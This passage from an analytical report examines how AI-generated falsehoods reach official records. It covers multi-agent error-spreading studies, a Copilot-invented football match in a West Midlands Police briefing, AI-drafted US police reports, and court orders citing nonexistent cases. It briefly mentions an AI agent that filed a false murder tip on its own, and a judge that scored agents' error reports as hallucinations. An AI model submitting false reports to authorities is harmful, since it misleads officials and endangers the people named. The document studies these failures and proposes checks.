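Teams with some form of cross-checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. Teams without checking made 4.6% more errors than single agents. Coordinators were especially good at catching omissions. Agents failed to use information they already had in 8.3% of cases in teams with a coordinator, compared with 24.1% in unchecked teams and 16% to 25% for single agents.

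Checking reduces errors, but it didn't raise the overall completion rate much. Talking to one another takes effort that the agents could have used on the task. A team with a coordinator took about 28 turns where a single agent took 7. The extra turns were worth it in financial analysis, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. Even there, most of the gain came from dividing the work, since teams without checking had already raised completion from 35% to about 55%. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last, so splitting it up hindered the agents.

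In benefit work, agents could read medical and income records in parallel, but applying a chain of eligibility rules looks more like the crafting task. The paper's most robust statistical finding was that adding agents tended to make results worse where a single agent already completed more than about 45% of tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more kinds of work, and a full team may become harder to justify even where a separate check of the facts is still worthwhile.

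Kim and colleagues also report that unchecked teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Unchecked teams failed to complete 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agents' rate of 53%.

In a separate study, Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested a defence that included checking against outside evidence. Six agents running on different models discussed 1,317 quiz questions for five rounds. Jamshidi modelled the chance that one agent adopts another's claim as

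P = σ(β₁c − β₂d + β₃s)

Here c is the confidence of the agent that made the claim, d is how much the two agents disagree, and s is how much influence the network's layout gives that agent over the other. The β values are weights, and σ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. If all the weights are 2, d is 0.2 and s is 0.5, raising c from 0.4 to 0.9 increases the chance that the other agent adopts the claim from 80% to 92%. The formula has no term for whether the claim is true. This is an assumption of the model rather than a finding, but it explains why agents that can consult only one another can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

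The defence checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to unreliable agents, limited what they could pass on and cut off the worst of them. The hallucination rate fell from 11.8% to 7.2%, and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%. Jamshidi also calculated a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for infections. False claims keep spreading if this number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. The defence lowered it from 1.08 to 0.81, and from 1.21 to 0.92 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections.

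These results come from using all four measures together, so they don't show what an outside check would achieve alone. A checker can also look up the answers to quiz questions, whereas the truth about Mrs Hollis's wages is in her file and perhaps her employer's records. Without access to either, a checker could offer little more than another opinion.

Automatic scoring can penalize an agent for catching another agent's mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a test in which three agents planned a trip for two people. The experimenters had given the booking agent the wrong destination and airport, and had given the adviser the weather for the wrong month. When an agent reported a teammate's error, the automatic judge counted the report as a hallucination, apparently because it contained the false detail. An agency that scored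 its agents this way could remove the one that caught the most mistakes.

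## False information in police files: a football ban and AI-drafted reports

The experiments on chains of agents used test questions and invented cases. In October 2025, false statements from an AI search tool went into a real police report in Birmingham, England, while officials were deciding whether Israeli football supporters could attend a match. In the United States, many police departments have begun using language models to write first drafts of reports on arrests and other incidents.

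Neither system acted alone, unlike an AI agent that submitted a false murder tip itself. In Birmingham, the tool only retrieved information, and officers wrote and approved the report. The American tools write drafts, which officers edit and sign. In both cases, at least one person could have removed any false statement before the document was final.

### The match against West Ham

Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, played at Aston Villa's ground in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police had good reason to expect trouble. In early September the force received intelligence of high local tension, including a call in some communities for people to "arm themselves", according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), an inquiry report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee.

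The force at first planned for away fans to attend. It changed its mind mainly because of the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. On 1 October 2025, West Midlands officers discussed that match with Dutch commanders on a video call that nobody recorded. The West Midlands officer who took handwritten notes wrote them up in an email and then disposed of the originals.

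Formally, the police only made a recommendation. A safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council considered it, and the council made the decision on the group's advice, as the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs.

Officers briefed the group on 7 October, and the next day the operation's commander asked it to review whether away supporters should attend. The group's chair wanted a "slightly more clear rationale". The commander replied on 10 October with a letter about the violence in Amsterdam, and some of the letter's contents came from an AI search. On 16 October the group advised that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets.

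The Prime Minister called this "the wrong decision", and the group met again on 24 October. This time its chair had asked the police to set out their evidence in writing, for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The police report said Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The ban stayed in place, and Aston Villa played Maccabi without away fans.

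*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) listed eight inaccuracies in the report, including the invented match. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, had spoken to the Dutch commanders and read the official Dutch accounts.

| Claim in the report of 24 October | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
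| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
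| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Other people threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

### How much Copilot contributed to the ban

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the police first mentioned it to the group eight days after the decision. At most it helped keep the ban in place, and even that seems unlikely, since a sentence about when Maccabi last played in Britain would have mattered little compared with the claims about Amsterdam.

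Those claims are harder to assess because the MPs' report does not trace each one to its source, though the MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the important ones also began with a Copilot query. At least one error seems to have been made entirely by people. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers on the call, but in connection with an Israeli match in Paris.

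Some of the Copilot material was in the letter of 10 October, so it reached the group's chair before the ban. Officers did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, though Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind. But the commander had already raised the question of away fans on 8 October and wrote the letter because the chair wanted better reasons. Without the date of the Copilot search, it is unclear whether the results helped the police form their view or only defend it.

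Cooke attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for a view one already holds. The pattern in the table fits this explanation. The sentence about West Ham is neutral, but the other seven errors all made the fans or the disorder look worse. The claim about the river even reversed what had happened, since the victim was actually a Maccabi fan. The force had read the Dutch reports that contained the correct version, the equivalent of page 96 in the Hollis file, but still used the wrong account.

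A search tool that writes fluent answers may be especially risky for someone with confirmation bias, because it can make up details that support what they already believe. Whether this happened in Birmingham is unclear, because Cooke's letter doesn't quote the search and the question may have been neutral.

Other failures had nothing to do with AI. The written report did not go through the force's intelligence unit, which should have validated it. Officers did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban, so they did not hear from people who might have challenged their view of the fans. They also told the group far more about the danger from Maccabi supporters than about threats against those supporters. Councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the group, and the MPs could not say with confidence that politics had played no part. Neither the MPs nor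 Cooke found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the police.

This suggests that the police would probably have recommended a ban without Copilot. The tool added false support to a case that officers were already overstating, and senior officers repeated some of its answers to the safety group and to Parliament. One officer told Cooke that the force had also based its main messages to the media on material in the report. In the experiments on agents, a false claim gained authority as it passed down a chain, but here the chain consisted almost entirely of people.

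### Six weeks to identify the source

Anyone could have found out within minutes that West Ham had not played Maccabi, but it took much longer to learn where the sentence came from. When MPs asked Guildford about it on 1 December 2025, he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to say that it had come from Copilot.

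By then, someone at the force had told Cooke's inspectors that the sentence was "an AI hallucination". The MPs concluded that Guildford had not misled them intentionally, because staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not initially told him. They still criticised his "lack of professional curiosity", since they had asked him directly about AI five weeks before he again denied using it.

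Cooke published his findings on 14 January. The same day, Mahmood said she had no confidence in Guildford, the first time in two decades that a home secretary had said this of a police chief, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). The force said it was "extremely sorry" but denied any deliberate distortion, as Black Country Radio's *Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood says she has no confidence in police chief* reported. Guildford stepped down that month and received £57,800 when he left, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*.

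In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating the conduct of five people. It saw signs of possible gross misconduct by three of them: a senior officer who helped compile the report, a member of staff, and Guildford. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer. In its statement, it described the briefing of 24 October as the basis of the ban, which can be true only of the second meeting.

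The examples above involve carelessness, but a Derbyshire police officer is accused of acting deliberately. *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) reports that the officer is under criminal investigation over claims that they used AI to fabricate evidence, and that this is thought to be the first such case in Britain.

### From body camera to signed report

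American police reports affect people's lives more routinely than a briefing about a football match does. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it affects whether prosecutors bring charges, whether a judge detains someone and what plea that person accepts. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so a false statement in a report may never be challenged at trial.

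According to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026), hundreds of American police departments use Draft One, a tool made by the body-camera company Axon. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model writes a narrative from the transcript. The officer then fills in missing facts, corrects mistakes and approves the report. In Warren, Michigan, officers testing the tool had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

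An error can enter at any of these steps. In Anchorage, Alaska, the deputy police chief pointed out that the software has no record of what an officer saw but did not say aloud, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. If a driver pushes a bag under the seat, the bag will be missing from the draft unless someone mentioned it. The officer then has to notice the omission in a draft that reads as if it were complete.

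Unrelated sound causes the opposite problem. In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, received an AI-drafted report that said an officer had turned into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing at the scene, and the software treated its dialogue as part of the incident, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). A sergeant said the department had learned from this "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports".

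A less obvious and much more dangerous error than the frog came to light in October 2026, when Australia's ABC News reported on a test of Draft One. Fradella and White recount that the draft described a person with a hidden firearm as having previously threatened a woman's life. On the recording, she had said there were "no threats or anything like that". The test used an old case, and the officer reviewing the draft caught the mistake.

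The published account does not explain how the statement got reversed. If the transcription missed the word "no", the language model may have accurately summarized a faulty transcript. If the transcript was correct, the model changed its meaning. Either way, the sentence would look plausible in a file about a hidden gun, and only someone who replayed the recording or remembered the conversation well would know it was false. Replaying every recording would use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

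Simpler tools also make mistakes. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, spent seven months testing Form One, an Axon product that fills in fields such as names and addresses. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes emails, obtained by Forbes, in which officers said Form One got names and number plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

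### Whether the tools save time

The main argument for the tools is that they save time. Officers can spend hours on reports when they could be on patrol, and many American forces are short of staff. Axon's chief executive has said that Draft One could free up 25% of an officer's time. Despite the frog error, the Heber City sergeant estimated that he saved six to eight hours a week. Police in Campbell, California, estimated that they saved about 50 hours in their first month of testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster.

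Police users also think the technology improves the reports themselves. A page from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, which supports local policing, describes users who value a record of everything people said, including remarks the officer didn't hear or has forgotten. One Oklahoma City detective said the technology could keep officers "more accountable". This argument is reasonable because an officer writing from memory hours later will also get things wrong.

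The figures for time saved are less convincing. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, said reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, a 65% reduction. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Axon's advertising quoted the same force as saying the tool cut writing time by 82%. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, called the advertised figure "flimsy" because it relied on officers' own estimates.

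Even accurate timings can mislead if officers choose when to use the tool. Suppose a simple report takes 10 minutes and a complicated one takes 40, with or without AI. Suppose also that officers use the tool for 80 of 100 simple reports but 20 of 100 complicated ones. The AI-assisted reports will take 16 minutes on average and the others 34, although the tool saved no time.

Random assignment avoids this problem. In *No man's hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, access to Draft One. They used time stamps to measure 755 reports from start to filing and found that the tool did not make writing faster. Adams had expected it to, and Barter was a lieutenant in the Manchester force, so hostility towards the police or the technology can't easily explain the result.

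One trial in one force can't show whether the tool saves time in every department, and Axon may have improved it since 2024. But Anchorage also found no time saving in its own test. A 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to a summary by Adams quoted by the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation.

Officers may believe they are working faster. In a survey after a randomised trial at one agency, 48% of the officers who had used an AI report tool said it saved time, but their views of its speed did not differ significantly from those of officers who hadn't used it. Correcting a draft may feel easier than starting from a blank page.

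### Whether the reports are accurate

A later experiment compared the quality of reports from a randomised trial. As the ACLU describes it, 92 senior officers with long experience of approving reports read a selection of 80, 20 of which began as Draft One drafts. The officers were not told which ones, and their guesses were no better than a coin toss.

They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (p = 0.038), a difference large enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Overall quality did not differ reliably, although the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read.

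The evidence on accuracy is suggestive but not strong. The reviewers scored each report on five measures. If these were independent and AI made no difference to any of them, chance would produce at least one result this striking about 18% of the time. But the AI-assisted reports also tended to score worse on the other four measures, and given the known faults of language models, accuracy is the measure AI would most likely affect. The scores measure how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, not how many statements contradicted the recordings.

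The reviewers approved both kinds of report at the same rate, so any doubts they had about the AI-assisted ones did not stop those reports from going through. A supervisor's approval may therefore be weak protection against a plausible error like the invented threat.

The prosecutor's office for the Seattle area told police not to use AI to write reports, according to Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*. The office warned that some errors were "so small that they will be missed in review", although officers must declare under penalty of perjury that a report is accurate. WXYZ's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) found that a small but growing number of Michigan departments have adopted the tools.

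### Speakers whom the software misunderstands

Accuracy may also depend on who is speaking. The ACLU (2024) cites studies in which speech recognition systems made far more mistakes with African American English than with standard American English. Similar errors could affect people with foreign accents. The cited studies concern speech recognition in general, so they don't give an error rate for Draft One. Adams and colleagues' trial measured writing time, so it can't show whether accuracy differs between speakers.

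Officers who check carefully would reduce such a gap in absolute terms but might not close it. Suppose two witnesses each speak 400 words. The software mishears 5% of the first witness's words and 15% of the second's, and the officer corrects 90% of the errors in each statement. The first statement ends up with two errors and the second with six, still three times as many. The gap would be wider if the officer also found the second witness's dialect hard to follow.

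The language model could add its own bias. Hofmann and colleagues found that older models were prejudiced against African American English, and a model with that prejudice might describe a witness who speaks it less favourably, even from a perfect transcript. They did not test models on writing police reports, so the effect might be smaller or absent there.

A police force could find out with a version of the counterfactual test. Actors would record the same conversation in two dialects, with the same background noise, and the tool would draft several reports from each recording. The force could compare the transcripts to find errors in speech recognition, then give the model matching, correct transcripts in each dialect to see whether the drafting step added any bias.

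### Why the first draft matters

To examine real reports in this way, an auditor needs both the software's first draft and the signed version. The EFF obtained police records and found that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a report Draft One wrote and which an officer wrote, according to Above the Law. It concluded that the tool "seems deliberately designed to avoid audits".

The example below shows what an auditor loses when nobody saves the draft. Two forces each produce 1,000 reports.

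| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts with a false statement | 200 | 60 |
| False drafts that officers corrected | 150 | 10 |
| Signed reports with a false statement | 50 | 50 |

Force A has poor software and fairly careful officers, who catch 75% of the faulty drafts. Force B has better software, but its officers catch only 17%. Force A therefore needs a better tool, while force B needs to change how its officers review drafts. An auditor with only the signed reports and the camera footage would find 50 faulty reports in each force and might treat the two alike. The auditor also couldn't tell from the signed reports whether officers had added any of the false statements themselves.

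Running the software again would not solve the problem, because the new draft might differ from the lost one, and the vendor may have updated the tool since. Without the original draft, a defence lawyer who finds a false sentence can't establish whether the officer misremembered the event or failed to correct the software's mistake. That uncertainty lets the officer blame the software and the vendor blame the officer, who signed the report.

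States have begun to regulate AI-drafted police reports, as Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* describes. Utah's Senate Bill 180, passed in 2025, requires a notice on any report written partly or wholly with generative AI, and the officer must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, also requires disclosure and an officer's signature. Police there must also keep the first draft for as long as the final report, together with a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from.

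A defendant's lawyer can learn from a Utah-style notice that AI helped write the report, but not which sentences it wrote. Under California's rule, the lawyer can compare the draft with the signed report line by line, if she can obtain the draft.

Even if Britain had passed the same rules, neither law would have covered the search in Birmingham, because Copilot supplied facts for a briefing and did not draft an incident report. Police could have applied an equivalent safeguard by saving the question and Copilot's answer in the intelligence file and noting every sentence that relied on them. Guildford could then have answered the MPs correctly in December, and the officer compiling the report would have had a reason to look up the West Ham match before sending it.

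## Court orders that cited cases that do not exist

In Birmingham, false statements reached officials who were about to make a decision. In three American cases that came to light in 2025, the court orders themselves, issued in a judge's name, contained false statements.

False citations are far more common in briefs and other filings, but they can do more damage in an order. The other side has every reason to attack a brief, while an order has legal force, other lawyers can cite it, and appeal judges generally presume that the judge who made it followed the law.

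None of the systems involved acted alone. Two federal judges each said that a junior staff member had used an AI tool for research or drafting, and that the draft had then mistakenly gone onto the docket, the court's official record of a case. In the third case, a Georgia divorce, the appeal judges suspected that AI had been used but could not confirm it.

### A divorce in Georgia

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) of the Georgia Court of Appeals set out the history of the case. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which means printing a notice instead of delivering the papers to her, and the court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked the court to reopen the case. She said she had moved to Texas after they separated and that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her.

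The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. After a hearing, the trial judge refused to reopen the divorce, in an order that relied on two of those cases. The order indicated that Lynch had prepared it. American trial judges often ask one side, usually the winner, to draft the order, and can then sign the lawyer's text with few changes.

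Shahid appealed and pointed out in her brief that the two cases were fictitious. Lynch responded with a brief that did not address the point and cited 15 cases, of which seven were invented and four were real but irrelevant. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to request legal fees for the appeal, which Georgia law does not allow.

Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one Georgia's appeal judges normally presume that the trial judge ruled correctly. Watkins held that two nonexistent cases cited in the order were enough to overturn that presumption. On 30 June 2025 the appeals court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow, payable to Shahid.

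The appeal judges did not determine "who (or what)" had put the fictitious cases into the order. The order would probably still stand if Shahid had not appealed, or if nobody on her side had looked up the two cases.

### Judge Neals and the intern

On the day of the Georgia ruling, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion that let shareholders continue a lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later a lawyer for the company wrote to him about several errors, which the ABA Journal listed in *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. In three earlier lawsuits that Neals cited in the shareholders' favour, the courts had ruled against shareholders. The opinion also contained quotations that do not appear in the cases it cited, and it attributed two statements to CorMedix or its chief executive that the lawyer said neither had made.

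The three cases were real, although Neals apparently gave the wrong court and year for one. Checking that they existed would therefore not have revealed that he had their outcomes backwards. All three errors favoured the side he ruled for.

Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the letter and issued a new one in August, which again let the lawsuit continue. Outsiders can't tell whether the false support never mattered to the result, or whether the first opinion settled the conclusion and the second only gave better reasons for it.

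Senator Charles Grassley (2025), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Neals to explain. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, violating both his policy and the law school's, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket before the usual checks. He had given staff the policy orally and has since put it in writing. Grassley had also complained that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to a footnote that mentions it, but the footnote describes only a "preliminary draft opinion" issued inadvertently, so a reader would not learn from it that anything in the draft was false.

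### Judge Wingate's two versions

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The errors in his order went beyond case law. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that it listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and two officials in roles in which nobody had sued them. The order also quoted four phrases that are not in the law and cited statements from four people who, in the appeal judges' words, "may not even exist".

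Lawyers for the state pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version and called the mistakes "clerical". In his letter for the Senate, Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft had gone out without the normal review. He explained that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information rather than an error of legal reasoning. The order's four unknown witnesses fit the usual meaning of "clerical error" less well than the wrong year in the case number, which appears twice in his letter.

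His explanation accounts for the first order but not for its replacement. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the replacement still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025.

In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had later granted and moved the case to another judge. Its reasons included the fabrications and its view that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job". The state can enforce the law again while the case continues. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no penalty. Smith referred to Wingate's "AI agent", but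 Wingate said the tool only helped with a draft and people did the rest.

Both judges took their faulty orders off the public docket, saying they did not want anyone to cite them. That protects later readers from the false statements but also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. The Fifth Circuit judges could examine Wingate's first order only because the state had attached a copy to another filing, and Smith described the panel as "lucky" to have it. A court could warn readers and still preserve the record by leaving the order on the docket with "withdrawn" across every page.

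In Britain, the reported errors have mostly been in what people submit to courts. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases by October 2026. Recently, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case in her argument to the High Court, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". A judge may well trust the state's own prosecutor more than a litigant without a lawyer, so a prosecutor's false citation has a better chance of ending up in a ruling.

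### More than 2,300 cases, but no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database that is the usual source for the scale of the problem. It held 690 cases in mid-December 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

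Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. Nobody knows how many filings were written with AI, so we cannot calculate what share of them contained false material.

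Even the trend in the database can mislead, because it depends on how often judges check citations. Suppose courts receive 1,000 filings with invented cases in one year and discuss 400 of them in written decisions. The next year they receive 800, but judges check more often and discuss 500. The database would show a 25% rise, although the true number fell by 20%.

More recently, the number of reported cases has fallen. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and he does not think hallucinations are a major problem for courts. He may be right, but the counts for the latest quarters are probably incomplete. The 2026 figures total 1,390, leaving 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin must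 have added many of the older ones after that, and he may still add more from autumn 2026.

Very few entries concern a judge's own mistake. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. About 20 entries named neither, a group that includes expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges. A few judges may also appear in entries that name a lawyer. The small number is only partly reassuring, because a false citation in an order is discovered only if someone checks the judge's work.

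### How a false precedent could spread

An invented case could pass from a lawyer's filing into a proposed order, then into the signed order and a legal database, where another AI system might find it and cite it as real. Some of these steps have already happened, but in separate court cases.

| Step | What has happened |
|---|---|
| From a filing to a signed order | The two invented cases in Lynch's response reappeared in the Georgia order |
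| From an order to another lawyer's filing | Lawyers in a second lawsuit cited Neals's opinion before he withdrew it |
| From a court opinion to a legal database | Two databases took in the text of an invented case in 2023 |
| From a database to another AI system's answer | None of these cases shows this |

About three weeks later, lawyers for shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, offered Neals's opinion to the court as further support. Defence lawyers spotted some of the errors, and the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw it. An excerpt published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) shows that CorMedix's lawyers mentioned the Outlook case when they wrote to Neals.

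In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case of its kind, two New York lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion, with a watermark warning against citing it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, still loaded its full text and added links to the cases it cited, some of which led to other fake cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both companies replaced the text with an image within days. Three years later, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, as an example of a fake case.

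So that case has not fooled lawyers and judges in large numbers, although it was a convincing imitation. Its citation led to a real but different case, and it listed a real judge among its authors, as the Fifth Circuit noted in a 2026 ruling. One of Lynch's inventions, *Miller v. Miller*, also looked real because one of its two citations led to a real criminal appeal by someone named Miller. A person in a hurry could look up either invented case by its citation, find a real case and check no further.

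Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice on opinions that discuss false citations, and they leave those citations unlinked. This should also help AI systems that search the databases, provided they read the notice along with the text. But someone must first recognise that a citation is false. Before Shahid's appeal, the Georgia order would have looked like any other. A search for one of the invented cases it cited could have returned the order itself, a genuine court document that seemed to confirm the case existed. In the Hollis example, agents made a similar mistake when they counted one note as two sources.

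### How often legal tools invent things

Stanford researchers published the best-known measurements of how often AI models answer legal questions falsely. In a 2024 study, they asked three general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Meta more than 200,000 legal questions. When asked about a court's core ruling, the models gave false answers at least 75% of the time, according to a law review article that Watkins quotes. In 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested tools made for lawyers, which retrieve documents before answering, and found that they gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time, UNC Law Library reports.

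Neither figure measures how often a citation will be fake. Watkins noted that 73% of the citations in Lynch's brief were bogus and called this consistent with the use of a general-purpose model. The two percentages are close, but one measures wrong answers about rulings and the other measures bad citations in a single brief. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that Lynch used AI, and the invented cases are much stronger evidence.

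The models in the first study date from 2023 or earlier, so its rate should not be applied to current ones. In newer tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client did not need to concede, dropped good arguments, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that such errors can look like ordinary legal writing and involve real cases. If models keep improving, Charlotin's count could fall while the remaining errors become harder to catch.

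Specialist legal products do not remove the risk. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dealt with a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the danger persists even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, courts named the tool in only 117. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These numbers are little help in judging which tool is safest, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one.

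### The case for using AI in court

Courts have backlogs, and Wingate mentioned his "very busy docket". Law clerks spend much of their time reading and summarising files. A tool that did this reliably would let judges decide cases sooner, which matters a good deal to someone waiting for custody of a child or unpaid wages. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that after Neals announced his ban, other judges and law professors argued that courts had more to gain from embracing the technology. Human judges have faults too, and in Posner and Saran's mock appeal, GPT-4o ignored a sympathetic portrayal that had swayed real judges.

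The argument is even stronger for people without lawyers. Hicks notes that many of them use AI because they can't get a lawyer. The research services that lawyers rely on also cost money, and even the lawyers in *Mata* blamed their limited subscription. People representing themselves make up most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. That shows they are exposed to the risk, but not that AI leaves them worse off, because the database doesn't include people whom a chatbot helped to find the right form or a real precedent.

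### Which checks would have worked

Rules on AI vary between courts. In July 2025 the federal judiciary sent all its judges and staff interim guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised for the Senate. The guidance advises them to verify everything AI produces, warns against handing decisions to AI, and asks users to consider whether to disclose their use of it. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

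The false statements in the three sets of orders call for different checks.

| What was false | Whose order | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of a case | Georgia trial court, Wingate | Looking up the citation |
| The outcome of a real case | Neals | Reading the case |
| A quotation from a case or law | Neals, Wingate | Searching the source for the words |
| The parties and witnesses | Wingate | Comparing the order with the court's own file |

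Software can do the first check cheaply. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free tool that looks up one citation at a time, and a version for developers that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks, who writes for the organisation, says the tool can't check whether a case supports the point a lawyer cites it for.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches a printed copy of each cited case to the final draft. Attaching copies should stop invented cases such as *Cousins*, because there is no case to print. It would stop errors like Neals's only if somebody also read the copies.

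There is little evidence so far that any of these rules work. Neals already had a ban, and his intern broke it. A disclosure rule would have had the same weakness, because it relies on the person who used the tool to say so. Both judges also had citation-checking software and several levels of review, but by their accounts the drafts went through none of it. The most direct remedy would be a filing system that blocks an order until someone records that the checks are complete. To prevent a repeat of the Georgia case, judges would instead need to check an order drafted by one side as carefully as they would check that side's brief.

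Courts could measure the problem by checking a random sample of orders, without waiting for someone to complain. If one order in 1,000 cited a nonexistent case, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such order. Software could look up every citation, and a clerk would examine only those it failed to find. Repeating the check each year, in courts with and without a given rule, would give the first real evidence of whether the rule has any effect.

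## An AI agent's false murder tip and other forms sent to government

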